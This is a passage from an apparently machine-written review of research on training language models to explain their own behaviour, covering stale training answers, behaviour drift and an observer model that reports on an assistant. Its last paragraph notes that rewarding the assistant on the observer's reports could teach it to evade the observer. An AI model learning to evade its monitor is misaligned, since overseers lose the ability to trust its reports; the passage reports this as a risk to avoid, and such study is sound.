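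Mayne and colleagues got better results from explanations without special training, but they used structured records, such as a patient's symptoms, and the causes of a mistake in a long conversation are harder to list. Karvonen and colleagues also caution that the strong readers already predicted well from the transcripts, which left less room for explanations to help.

### Keeping the answers up to date

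Training a model to report on its behaviour can also change that behaviour, as Blandfort and Pawar found with models' tendency to answer "yes". Counterfactual reflection training was meant to cause such a change. But when the aim is an accurate explanation, the change means that the training answers describe how the model used to behave.

Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it. This keeps the answers correct, but the model doing the explaining is not quite the model being explained. Cheah and colleagues trained models on influences measured at the start and did not check how much the models changed afterward. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores compare explanations with the trained model's decisions or the original's. If they use the original's, an explanation could score high even if it no longer fits what the trained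 model does.

Out-of-date answers may do less harm than this suggests. In an experiment in *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers regenerated the training answers at every step so that a chosen share agreed with Qwen3-8B's current behaviour and the rest were deliberately wrong. When at least 70% agreed, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour, but at 60% or below they matched neither. Training can therefore work despite a fair number of wrong answers, at least for exam questions with hints, the only case where the researchers located this threshold.

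Developers can also try to keep a model's behaviour from changing during training. In one version of the CHIVE training, Karvonen and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B for drifting from its original responses to ordinary prompts. The penalty kept its behaviour almost unchanged, but its predictions about itself didn't improve, so drift probably wasn't what had limited their accuracy.

The observer's training included a similar safeguard, but the assistant's responses still shifted. The assistant also became more accurate after the training when the researchers questioned it directly instead of the observer, with its AUC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. It may have gained some of the observer's ability to report, or its behaviour may have become easier to detect. Easier detection probably accounts for only part of the gain, because the outside model that read the transcripts improved much less, from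 0.828 to 0.848.

The assistant and the observer share the same network, so training the assistant could also make the observer less honest. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* therefore recommends against rewarding or penalising the assistant based on the observer's reports, since this could teach the assistant to evade the observer.
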